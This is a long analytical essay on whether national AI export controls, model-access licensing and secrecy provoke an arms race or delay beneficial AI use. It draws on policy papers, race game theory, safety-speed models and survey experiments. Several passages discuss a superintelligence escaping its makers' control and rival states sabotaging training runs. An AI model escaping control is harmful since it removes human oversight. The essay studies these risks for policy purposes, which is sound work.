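# Does Fortress-Style National Control of AI Fuel an Arms Race and Hold Back Beneficial Use?

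## What fortress-style control means and what is claimed about it

Fortress-style control of artificial intelligence is a national policy of keeping advanced AI, or what a country needs to build it, at home or among a few approved partners. Governments do this by denying others access, keeping the work secret or directing it themselves. Two countries, the United States and China, can do so on a large scale. They hold about ninety per cent of the computing power ("compute") behind frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and all fifty of the top-ranked models come from them, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Their decisions about who may buy chips or use models therefore affect almost everyone else.

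Critics of such policies claim that control makes rivals develop AI faster, or with less care, than they otherwise would (the racing claim), and that it slows or shrinks the beneficial use of AI, at home or abroad (the delay claim). Either could be true without the other. For example, a chip embargo might speed up a rival's programme without depriving any patient of a treatment. Defenders answer that the rivalry existed before the controls, that denying dangerous rivals the technology slows them down, and that a country with a secure lead has time to be careful.

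### The four forms

Some controls apply to inputs, meaning the specialised chips that do the computing and the machines that make them. The United States has restricted sales of both to China since October 2022.

Other controls apply to finished models. A government can control the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever holds them can run it. A US rule of January 2025 did this for the most advanced closed models, but the next administration withdrew it within months. A government can also leave the weights on the company's servers and decide who may use them remotely. The US government did this in June 2026, when it required a licence for any foreign person to use two models from the American developer Anthropic.

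Knowledge is harder to control, but a state can limit what researchers publish, whom laboratories hire, and where their staff travel. In China, leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before they go abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026).

Finally, a state can own or direct the work. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the most competent people at most mental tasks. The original Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that the US energy secretary was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" by February 2025. The commission's proposal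 was looser than the name suggests. It stressed public-private partnership and gave no investment plan, according to Tong in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

Public ownership alone is not fortress-style control, because it does not depend on keeping anything from a rival. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, for example, wants to take AI away from American oligarchs for the sake of Americans' jobs and freedom. R&D World also reported that President Trump said his team would "look into" giving the public a stake in AI companies.

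A country can adopt one form of control without the others, as the two leading producers do. China restricts travel by engineers at Alibaba and DeepSeek, yet both firms have published open-weight models, which anyone may download. The US government approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China in December 2025, but six months later it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two models.

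### What each claim needs

The racing claim is a chain, and it fails if any link does:

1. The rival notices the control.
2. The rival reads it as a threat.
3. The rival can respond, because it has the money, engineers, factories or other suppliers to do so.
4. The response goes beyond what the rival had planned anyway.

The first two links are familiar from the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions make another feel less safe, and they are easy to document for American chip controls. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compared how American and Chinese officials and online publics talked about R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. An article on the website of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described American restrictions as an attempt to strangle China's industrial development, and argued that sanctions only force Chinese firms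 to innovate on their own. So Chinese officials noticed the restrictions and felt threatened. The article doesn't establish whether the firms did more than they would have done anyway, since a state news agency had good reason to write it in either case.

The fourth link is also ambiguous, because it could refer to a rival's effort or its progress. A government that loses access to foreign chips may spend heavily on its own factories and still build a given model later than it would have with purchased chips. In that case, critics who point to the extra spending have shown that the government reacted, but not that it became a faster or less careful rival.

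The delay claim depends on fewer steps. Some people must lose access to a system or never get it, they must have no adequate substitute, and the benefit of what they would have done with it must outweigh the harm the control prevented. The first condition is sometimes clearly met. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses stopped mid-task when Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones.

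Substitutes complicate the argument for both sides. A hospital loses little if it can replace a forbidden American model with a free Chinese one, but a criminal can make the same switch, so the control also prevents little. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the worst combination, in which a country cannot get the best models to defend its networks while its attackers use models nearly as good. Beneficial use can also be delayed without any loss of access. If money and talent go to military projects, the civilian tool is never built, and that loss is hard to detect.

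### Frazier's case against strong sovereignty

That last kind of delay is central to *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (2025), in which the legal scholar Kevin Frazier makes both claims. AI sovereignty means domestic control over the things a country's AI depends on, which Frazier lists as data, compute, talent and energy. Under strong sovereignty all of these are domestic, while under weak sovereignty trusted allies control some of them.

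Frazier writes that most countries had settled for the weak kind by relying on Nvidia's chips or China's open models. In January 2025, the United States issued the "diffusion rule", which controlled model weights and sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies got nearly unrestricted access to American chips, a large middle group faced caps on what it could buy, and 25 adversaries were effectively banned from buying them. In Frazier's view, the United States then stopped being a reliable supplier, and other countries would now want everything at home.

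The damage follows from centralisation. A government that treats AI as a security matter has reason to route development through approved institutions with security clearances. Chip plants and giant computing clusters are also expensive, which favours state-backed bodies and firms with ties to defence. Military work then takes a disproportionate share of the money, ahead of health care, climate science and poverty reduction. Research that used to cross borders stays inside national laboratories, and open-source projects lose people and funds. As more countries become defensive, they cooperate less and eventually create the hostile world that each of them feared, which Frazier calls a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

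The mechanism is plausible, but Frazier does not measure the crowding out, and some of the examples fit it badly. France used its AI summit in February 2025 to promote Mistral, its leading AI company, to investors, which is ordinary industrial policy. Frazier also grants that models work markedly worse in Arabic, Thai or Punjabi than in English. This gives governments a civilian reason to build their own. Some of the demand for sovereignty also comes from Nvidia. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that the company coined the term "sovereign AI" and stands to sell the chips for it.

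Later events have both weakened and strengthened the argument. The Trump administration rescinded the diffusion rule a month after Frazier wrote, before its main obligations took effect. But the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models is stronger evidence that the United States is an unreliable supplier than anything available in April 2025. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that the order would push European governments further towards models of their own and poorer countries towards open-weight ones. These countries may waste a great deal of money if they duplicate American models, but they are allies and customers of the United States, so this would not be an arms race with it.

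Frazier proposes two remedies. He thinks the more feasible is a set of public-interest endowments. Each government would commit a fixed share of its military AI budget, say 5 per cent, to an independent body working on health, education or climate, and companies and philanthropies would add funds and compute. The more ambitious remedy is a system of access agreements in which sharing is the default, governments have to justify withholding, and members accept inspections in return for better access. The endowments leave national control of the whole chain in place. If they would work, much of the delay Frazier fears comes from how governments spend their AI budgets, and a government could fix it without lifting any export controls.

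### The case for denial

David Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, made the opposite case to the US Senate's banking committee on 11 June 2026, the day before the order on Anthropic's models. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, grants that China has excellent engineers, ample energy and a government able to mobilise both, but says it is short of computing power. He cites an estimate that Huawei, which makes China's best AI chips, would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or know-how abroad, are meant to keep that gap open.

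Feith disputes the racing claim, arguing that China would race even without the controls. China built up high-speed rail, solar power, batteries, electric vehicles, ships, drones and telecoms without comparable American controls to provoke it. Its drive for self-reliance long predates the chip rules and comes from Communist Party strategy, industrial policy and fear of foreign dependence. The controls deny China "time, tools, know-how, and scale". Relaxing them would not weaken the drive for self-reliance, but it would give China better equipment to pursue it. Feith takes Chinese AI companies' complaints about chip shortages, and the effort smugglers go to, as signs that the controls are constraining China.

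He also responds to the delay claim, arguing that American firms should innovate freely at home and sell confidently to allies, so that only adversaries go without. This answers the objection in principle, but the next day's order cut off allies as well.

The list of industries is good evidence that China's push for self-reliance began before 2022. It doesn't show how much harder China has pushed in chips because of the controls, which is the question in dispute.

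Feith wants the United States to win and says little about caution. The usual source for that part of the defence is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argues that a country can take time to make its systems safe, and negotiate an international safety regime from strength, only if it is far ahead rather than two weeks ahead.

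Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think this assumes too much. China would have to hold back from preventive war while the United States pulled decisively ahead, and then give in, or fall, without unacceptable harm. The American government would have to care enough about safety to use its lead for it, and they see little sign of that in an administration that seeks "global AI dominance". They add that an American monopoly could serve a dictator at home. The objection about the administration, unlike the one about China, could lapse with the next election. Still, Rendall and colleagues share Aschenbrenner's basic premise, since they object to racing because it leaves too little time for safety research, and a long lead would provide more.

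Some people oppose the state-run project but support the embargo. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, warned that a Manhattan Project for AI could backfire, and proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead. In their paper, quoted by Outlook Business, they argued that such a project assumes rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". Yet the Center for AI Safety built on the same paper when it urged the government to adopt robust export controls and mandatory location checks on advanced chips. The combination makes sense if Chinese leaders find chip controls much less provocative than a crash programme, but they may not, because an embargo that keeps China behind for good is also an enduring imbalance.

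Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further in *The Manhattan Trap* and reject the race itself. They argue that if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, then racing to build it risks both war between great powers and loss of control over the systems. They therefore see the usual reasons for racing as reasons to cooperate.

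### Arms race, competition and talk

In this debate, "race" can mean an arms race or a broader technology competition. An arms race is a competitive build-up of military capability in which each side responds to the other's efforts. Technology competition also includes firms competing for customers and scientists pursuing results. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon. They do accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military AI. An embargo might well intensify one kind of race and barely affect the other, so evidence about competition in commercial chatbots is weak evidence about an arms race in drones.

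Talk of a race is a third thing, and it has its own effects on policy. Industry-minded campaigners in the United States cited a race with China to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills and an AI accountability bill, according to the AI Now Institute. In the past few years, the same talk has also been used to justify subsidies and export controls. R&D World reported that in May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an AI order hours before it was due, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks phoned to argue that its 90-day review window would slow American laboratories in their competition with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments profess support for responsible AI but put off the rules that would bring it about.

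Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also fear that China may feel compelled to start racing if the story becomes widely believed. In that case, a belief about the rival would cause the loss of care, and a government could cut its safety rules because of that belief without restricting any chips.

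### Which came first

The claim that controls fuel an arms race is hard to test, mainly because rivalry also leads to controls. Governments restrict technology when they already fear a competitor, so tight controls and fast-advancing rivals will occur together whether or not the controls had any effect.

China's travel rules are a small example of why dates alone cannot show whether one country's controls are a reply to another's. The American order on Anthropic's models came on 12 June 2026. In July China's State Council published new rules on leaving the country. From 15 September, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (AFP, 2026) reported, the authorities could bar people from leaving if they judged them a danger to the country's industrial or technological security. Two weeks later *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some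 AI executives now needed permission to travel as well. The curbs look like a reply to the American order only if the count starts in June. Those on staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek were already in the news on 26 May, and China had restricted travel by state executives and sensitive researchers for years. The curbs may still be a reply to the chip rules of 2022, or China may have had more secrets worth keeping by 2026.

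Liu and Widder describe the same pattern in American policy. Export controls led Nvidia to sell China a weaker chip, a Chinese laboratory did well with it, and American officials took the result as a reason for more controls. Even the critics treat controls as a symptom of a race. Rendall and colleagues infer that no full race is under way partly because they do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. That inference may be sound, but if controls are a symptom of a race, it takes further evidence to show that they also cause one.

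Each case therefore needs an estimate of what the rival would have done without the control. Useful evidence includes plans and budgets from before the control, records of why the rival's leaders acted, and comparable industries that faced no control. Feith's list is a rough version of this last kind of evidence. Simply comparing the rival's progress before and after the control can mislead in either direction. If a government tightens its rules because a rival is already speeding up, the rules will appear to have caused a trend that began before them. If the rules deprive the rival of chips but also spur it to greater effort, the two effects may cancel out, and its progress will look unaffected even though both sides of the argument are partly right.

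## What models of races predict

A formal model can supply the missing comparison, at least in theory, because it specifies what a rival would do with and without the control. But different assumptions about what governments want and know lead to opposite conclusions about the same embargo.

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950, arises because no world government protects states from one another. Neighbours can't be sure why a state is arming, so they may arm too, and all of them can end up poorer and no safer even if nobody wants a war.

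In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether attack is easier than defence. If it is, even a peaceful state may do best to strike first, and a small shift in strength is alarming. The second is whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade, but a tank can be used for either defence or invasion. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and both kinds of preparation look the same.

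AI does badly on the second condition. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays for the research organisation RAND, Sarah Kreps points out that outsiders can count missiles but can't easily assess datasets, private code and computing clusters. Experts disagree about how AI does on the first condition. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite fear that AI will favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons or find an enemy's submarines. Others expect countermeasures to keep up.

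A chip embargo is ambiguous in the way Jervis described. The US government may intend only to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons. But hospitals and factories use the same chips, so to the Chinese government a defensive embargo looks much like an attempt to hold back the country's whole economy.

Whether this kind of pressure backfires depends on the rival's motives, which Jervis described in two models in 1976. In the spiral model, the rival is afraid. Pressure frightens it further and it arms in response, so the remedy is reassurance. In the deterrence model, the rival is ambitious and looks for weakness, so concessions encourage it and the remedy is firmness. Frazier's warning about a self-fulfilling prophecy fits the spiral model, and Feith's argument that China would race anyway fits the deterrence model.

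China's spending on domestic chips doesn't show whether its government is driven by fear or ambition, because either motive would lead it to spend the money. If the controls were relaxed, a frightened government should have less reason to hurry, while an ambitious one should buy the chips and continue as before.

### One control in two games

Game theorists express the same disagreement in payoff tables. Suppose two states each choose either to hold back from building superintelligence or to race for it. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the state choosing the row and the second is its rival's.

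The first game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must cooperate to catch a stag. The payoffs come from Katzke and Futerman, who call the game a trust dilemma.

| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Changing one number turns it into a prisoner's dilemma. Let a state that races alone get 12 instead of 2.

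| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| Race | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 1 each, although each would have got 10 if both had held back. In this model an embargo can't provoke the rival into racing, because the rival would race anyway, so the only open question is whether the embargo slows it down.

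In the stag hunt, a state wants to hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back whenever p is at least one in nine, or about 11 per cent. An embargo can therefore do harm even if it stops no chips, because the rival may take it as a sign that the state imposing it has begun to race. If Beijing had put the chance of American restraint at 15 per cent and the embargo cut that to 5 per cent, Beijing would switch from holding back to racing.

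Defenders of controls can use the same table, because a rival short of chips gains less from racing. If the shortage halved its payoff when both sides race, from 1 to 0.5, the rival would hold back if it were about 6 per cent confident that the other state would too, instead of 11 per cent. The embargo then reduces both the rival's trust and the amount of trust it needs, and the outcome depends on which falls further. The outcome also depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that were 9, the game would still be a stag hunt, but each state would have to be at least 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back.

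*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race between states such as the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows progress, a state that does more of it alone falls behind, so both do as little as they can get away with. This result follows almost directly from the formula for security, which leaves out the chance of a disaster. The paper justifies this omission on the grounds that governments fear defeat now and misaligned AI only later. That may be true of many governments, but the model assumes this short-sightedness and can't test it.

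Katzke and Futerman include the disaster in their model, and the result is a stag hunt. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The dispute is therefore largely about how much weight governments give to a catastrophe that would hit everyone.

### Safety, speed and the lead

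In the tables, racing is a yes-or-no choice. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each competitor instead chooses how careful to be, which makes it possible to study how a control affects safety.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and if it fails there is a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 minus its hostility if a rival's AI works. Hostility ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

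If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to overtake it by being reckless. With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 0.5, that level is 0.6. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which makes winning worth just under 0.3 to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability 0.6, and that success is worth 0.5 to the second team, for an expected value of 0.3. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be worth more to it than the 0.35 it would get from losing.

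The general rule comes from setting the two options equal. If s is the leader's safety level, overtaking is worth s minus the lead, and losing is worth (1 − hostility) × s. They are equal when

leader's safety = lead ÷ hostility,

with a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues derive this for any number of teams, with the lead measured over the second-placed team. Their leader uses its whole advantage for safety, much as Aschenbrenner hoped the United States would.

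A government that imposes export controls hopes to lengthen the lead, but it may also increase hostility. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Lead | Hostility | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Longer lead, same hostility | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Longer lead, more hostility | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the last row, the controls lengthen the lead by 50%, as intended, but the world is more dangerous than before. The danger would have stayed the same if hostility had also risen by 50%, to 0.75. Below the cap, controls make the leader safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase hostility.

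In the model, once the lead exceeds hostility, the leader is fully safe and a longer lead adds nothing. Hostility can't go above 1, so controls between bitter enemies can't raise it much. If hostility is already 0.9, it can rise by only a ninth, so any control that lengthens the lead by a larger proportion is an improvement. On this view, an embargo is riskiest between states that still get on fairly well.

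I would not lean on that second result, however, because it may not survive in a model with more than one step.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race over time. In the model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, while a capable and very hostile one takes the risk early. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) summarise Stafford as finding that a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high.

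The formula is also limited because it fixes capability before the teams choose how careful to be, so it can show a rival becoming less careful but not a rival working harder. If a country cut off from foreign chips builds its own industry and catches up years later, the lead shrinks and the leader's safety falls with it. In the model, the leader also cares about disaster as much as the modellers do. A government that thinks its AI can't go wrong would use the lead for something other than safety. Rendall and colleagues made this objection to Aschenbrenner.

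The gap between the top two teams tends to shrink as more teams join a race. When capabilities are spread evenly over a range, the average gap is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. If American restrictions push allies into building their own frontier models, as RUSI expects, they could shorten the American lead over the nearest competitor even while they hold China back. Controls that made competing too expensive for other countries would lengthen that lead.

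### What rivals know about each other

Fortress-style control usually involves secrecy as well as denial. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows every team's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams, where "range" is how widely capability varies. When the range is wide, skill matters more to winning than cutting corners does.

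| Two teams | Hostility 1, range 2 | Hostility 0.5, range 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 0% | 50% |
| Each knows its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone knows everything | 42% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both columns, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race. But a government can't keep its own laboratories from knowing how good they are, so the realistic choice is between the lower two rows. Between those, secrecy makes the race safer in the first column but more dangerous in the second.

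The reason is that secrecy changes which teams take risks. When capabilities are secret, a team takes risks if it knows it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, a close contest leads even strong teams to take risks.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, while Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In the latter model, a small advantage in performance can nearly guarantee victory or barely affect the odds, depending on what they call the decisiveness of the race. More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because skimping on safety is more likely to win the race. In the limit where luck disappears, their formula for the leader's safety is again the lead divided by hostility.

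Adding luck to the model changes its result on secrecy. Under openness, states that find they are far apart in the race compete less, but states that find they are close drop their precautions. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In the main simulation, with hostility at 0.9, open knowledge is safer until decisiveness reaches about 6 on the model's scale, and secrecy is safer above that.

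Two Cold War cases illustrate this. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile forces, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States rushed to build missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. A credible disclosure of the real numbers might have prevented much of that buildup. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect, because it publicly revealed that the contest was close, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. The cases show that both mechanisms can happen, but they were chosen to fit the model, and the space race carried little risk of a disaster affecting everyone.

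It is uncertain where AI falls on the scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with early research, when nobody knows what will work, and high decisiveness with the final stages. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the RAND collection that AI now improves fairly reliably as developers add computing power and data. If he is right, the race may already be decisive enough that secrecy about progress is the safer policy. But openness about progress also lets states check whether others are keeping an agreement, and this model does not include agreements.

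In a race model where the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, each side gains less from its own caution, so both become less careful. Denying a rival chips does not remove this danger if the rival can still run risky experiments on the chips it has.

### The Manhattan Trap

These models take the size of the prize as given, while Katzke and Futerman start their argument from it. They argue that the assumptions made by supporters of an American crash programme count against racing, but they don't claim that those supporters are right about the size of the prize.

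1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to happen the leap must be sudden, or rivals would keep up, and the system must be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent.
2. States are rational, know what superintelligence would mean, and put their own survival first.
3. A rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip plants before the project was finished, or steal the results.
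4. A system able to overwhelm great powers would be disastrous for its own maker if it escaped control. The sudden leap in premise 1 would also leave little time to learn how to control it.
5. Even a system under control would give the few people in charge of it enough power to overturn American democracy.
6. Both states would therefore prefer joint restraint to a race, and each would race only if it expected the other to.

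In the third step, rivals who can spy on a fortress project can copy it and erase its lead, while rivals who can't may have no way to stop it except force. A state could avoid this dilemma only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it could hide an enormous construction project, or if the race were so close that the rivals still expected to win. The first condition contradicts the reason for racing, and the last leaves no spare time for safety.

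The final step is weaker than the rest. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. Restraint becomes rational only if that second chance falls below 10 per cent. They propose lowering it through verification, which wouldn't need to be perfect because very large data centres are hard to hide. But an embargo that cut China's chances to 5 per cent would also remove the American reason to race, provided it didn't make China more determined.

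The paper mainly argues against a crash programme, and says that a country can seek a general technological advantage without one. A shorter version, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), distinguishes the two less carefully. It lists American export controls on chips and models among the signs that the country is moving towards a race. The premises don't establish that these controls are such a sign, because an embargo threatens a rival's survival only if the rival thinks it is part of a bid for superintelligence.

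### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) develop the third step into a theory of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for an AI monopoly, whether the state seems likely to succeed or to lose control of the system. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers.

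The rival would begin with espionage, then escalate to using insiders or hackers to covertly spoil a training run. After that it could openly attack cooling systems or power plants, bomb data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the data centre would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

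This prediction differs from the racing claim because the rival responds to a bid for monopoly by sabotaging it. If the threat of sabotage is credible, nobody makes the bid and superintelligence arrives later, but the risk of war is greater if someone misjudges the threat.

Fortress-style control can undermine such a standoff. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the standoff stays stable only if states can see and sabotage one another's projects. Security has to be good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let in a rival government. Hendrycks and colleagues want stronger protection for model weights and strict controls on chips to keep both from terrorists and pariah states, and they also want governments to be open about their data centres. Many of the measures that stop a criminal gang would also hinder Chinese intelligence.

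Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat of attack would work reliably. Cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in its development. They think an attack becomes much more plausible if one side's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself, because governments have risked nuclear war before to prevent a dangerous shift in power. On this account, the threat is weakest early on, when it could prevent a race with the least harm.

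### Companies, smaller prizes and faster progress

Katzke and Futerman treat each country as a single player that fears catastrophe, but most frontier AI comes from companies, which earn money from each advance and bear only part of the harm from a disaster. Two governments could therefore prefer mutual restraint while their companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. Brundage offers some evidence that companies face this pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did, and the time for outside testing before a release had shrunk from months in some cases to days or weeks. He notes that some of that reduction could be due to more mature testing.

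Restraint is still possible under commercial pressure, since a government can regulate its own companies. But that pressure gives governments a reason to doubt each other's promises, and it would keep American laboratories racing even if export controls were lifted.

Superintelligence also might not give a country a decisive military advantage. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the RAND collection that even with it, a country could not safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep systems off networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. If Fearon is right, the first premise of the Manhattan Trap is false, which removes most of the case for preventive war and the main support for a crash programme.

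A smaller prize would also make the safety-speed model's predictions less alarming. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity, as they use the term, depends not only on dislike but also on how much a state loses when its rival gets the technology first, which is why countries rarely take wild risks to build a slightly better fighter jet. But leaders act on what they believe the stakes to be. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Officials who tell the public that whoever wins AI will dominate the world may therefore raise the perceived stakes even if the technology hasn't changed.

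Kreps argues that faster progress could make the world safer. In her view, states miscalculate because they are uncertain about one another, so the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which a quick and visible transition would shorten. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to forecast how an adversary would interpret a sanction or a blockade, and rivals using similar forecasts would be less likely to start a war by mistake.

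The first part of this is consistent with the missile-gap story. The second is much more speculative, since governments could just as well use the same systems to deceive each other, and Kreps concedes that shared forecasts could spread mistakes. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade. If those people are right, the murky period may be short even if nobody hurries. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads developers to cut corners.

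Kreps's argument gives little support to fortress-style control, because it depends on governments publishing evaluations, revealing roughly how much compute they use and letting others track their progress. She admits that a state that opens up alone could be at a disadvantage, which means states again face a prisoner's dilemma, this time over secrecy.

### The position in October 2026

Rendall and colleagues combine several of these arguments in the most recent statement of the case against racing. A country that races may lose, may provoke a war, or may lose control of what it builds. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, but winning offers no protection from the third. They add that when several actors judge the danger differently, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for all of them, a problem that does not appear in a two-player model.

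They doubt that China is racing, and they take repeated American decisions to loosen chip controls as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently raced either. If they are right, the stag hunt is the better model for now, and each government's beliefs about the other matter more than they would in a prisoner's dilemma. But the evidence is mostly public behaviour, and a government with a secret programme would have every reason to behave the same way.

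Their most practical suggestion is for the United States to share research on making AI safe, even without an agreement. No country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, and during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The safety-speed model supports this suggestion. If better methods halved the speed lost to a given level of safety, the leader's safety level would double, up to the maximum. In the worked example, it would rise from 0.6 to 1 with no change in the lead or in hostility. However, some safety research also makes models more capable, so a government would have to decide which results it could safely share.

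## What experiments, simulations and surveys show

In the stag hunt, an embargo does harm when the rival sees it as a sign of aggression. Political scientists can't test this experimentally on governments, but they have tested how ordinary Chinese and American people interpret the other country's military moves.

### How people read a rival's precautions

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports matching survey experiments in China and the United States, using conflict scenarios set in the South China Sea and Hawaii. Respondents in both countries explained their own country's actions as defensive and the other's as offensive. This misreading, which drives the security dilemma, was stronger among the Chinese respondents.

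In the experiment, the researchers also tested a popular remedy by asking some respondents to consider the other side's view before giving their own. Abbe (2026) describes the results in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph. Americans became more willing to answer a Chinese step back with one of their own, but Chinese respondents became more inclined to escalate after an American step back because they saw it as weakness.

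Critics of chip controls can cite this as evidence that people do mistake precautions for threats. Supporters can reply that if Chinese leaders think like the Chinese respondents, relaxing the controls might encourage them to press harder, as Jervis's deterrence model predicts.

The Chinese backlash is the study's most striking result, but also its least settled. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reuses data from experiments in both countries, reports that considering the other side's view made people less keen to escalate, and that nationalism predicted hawkishness more consistently. The original data are also from 2016, before the chip controls, and American opinion of China has soured since. Abbe cites polls in which the share of Americans calling China an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024, and suspects that Americans may now react more as the Chinese did.

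*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) reports parallel experiments run in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. Respondents were prompted to think about four things that should make a rival less frightening: the difference between defensive and offensive forces, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the way each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. But a questionnaire prompt is much weaker than an inspection or a treaty, so the result is mainly evidence against reassurance by words alone.

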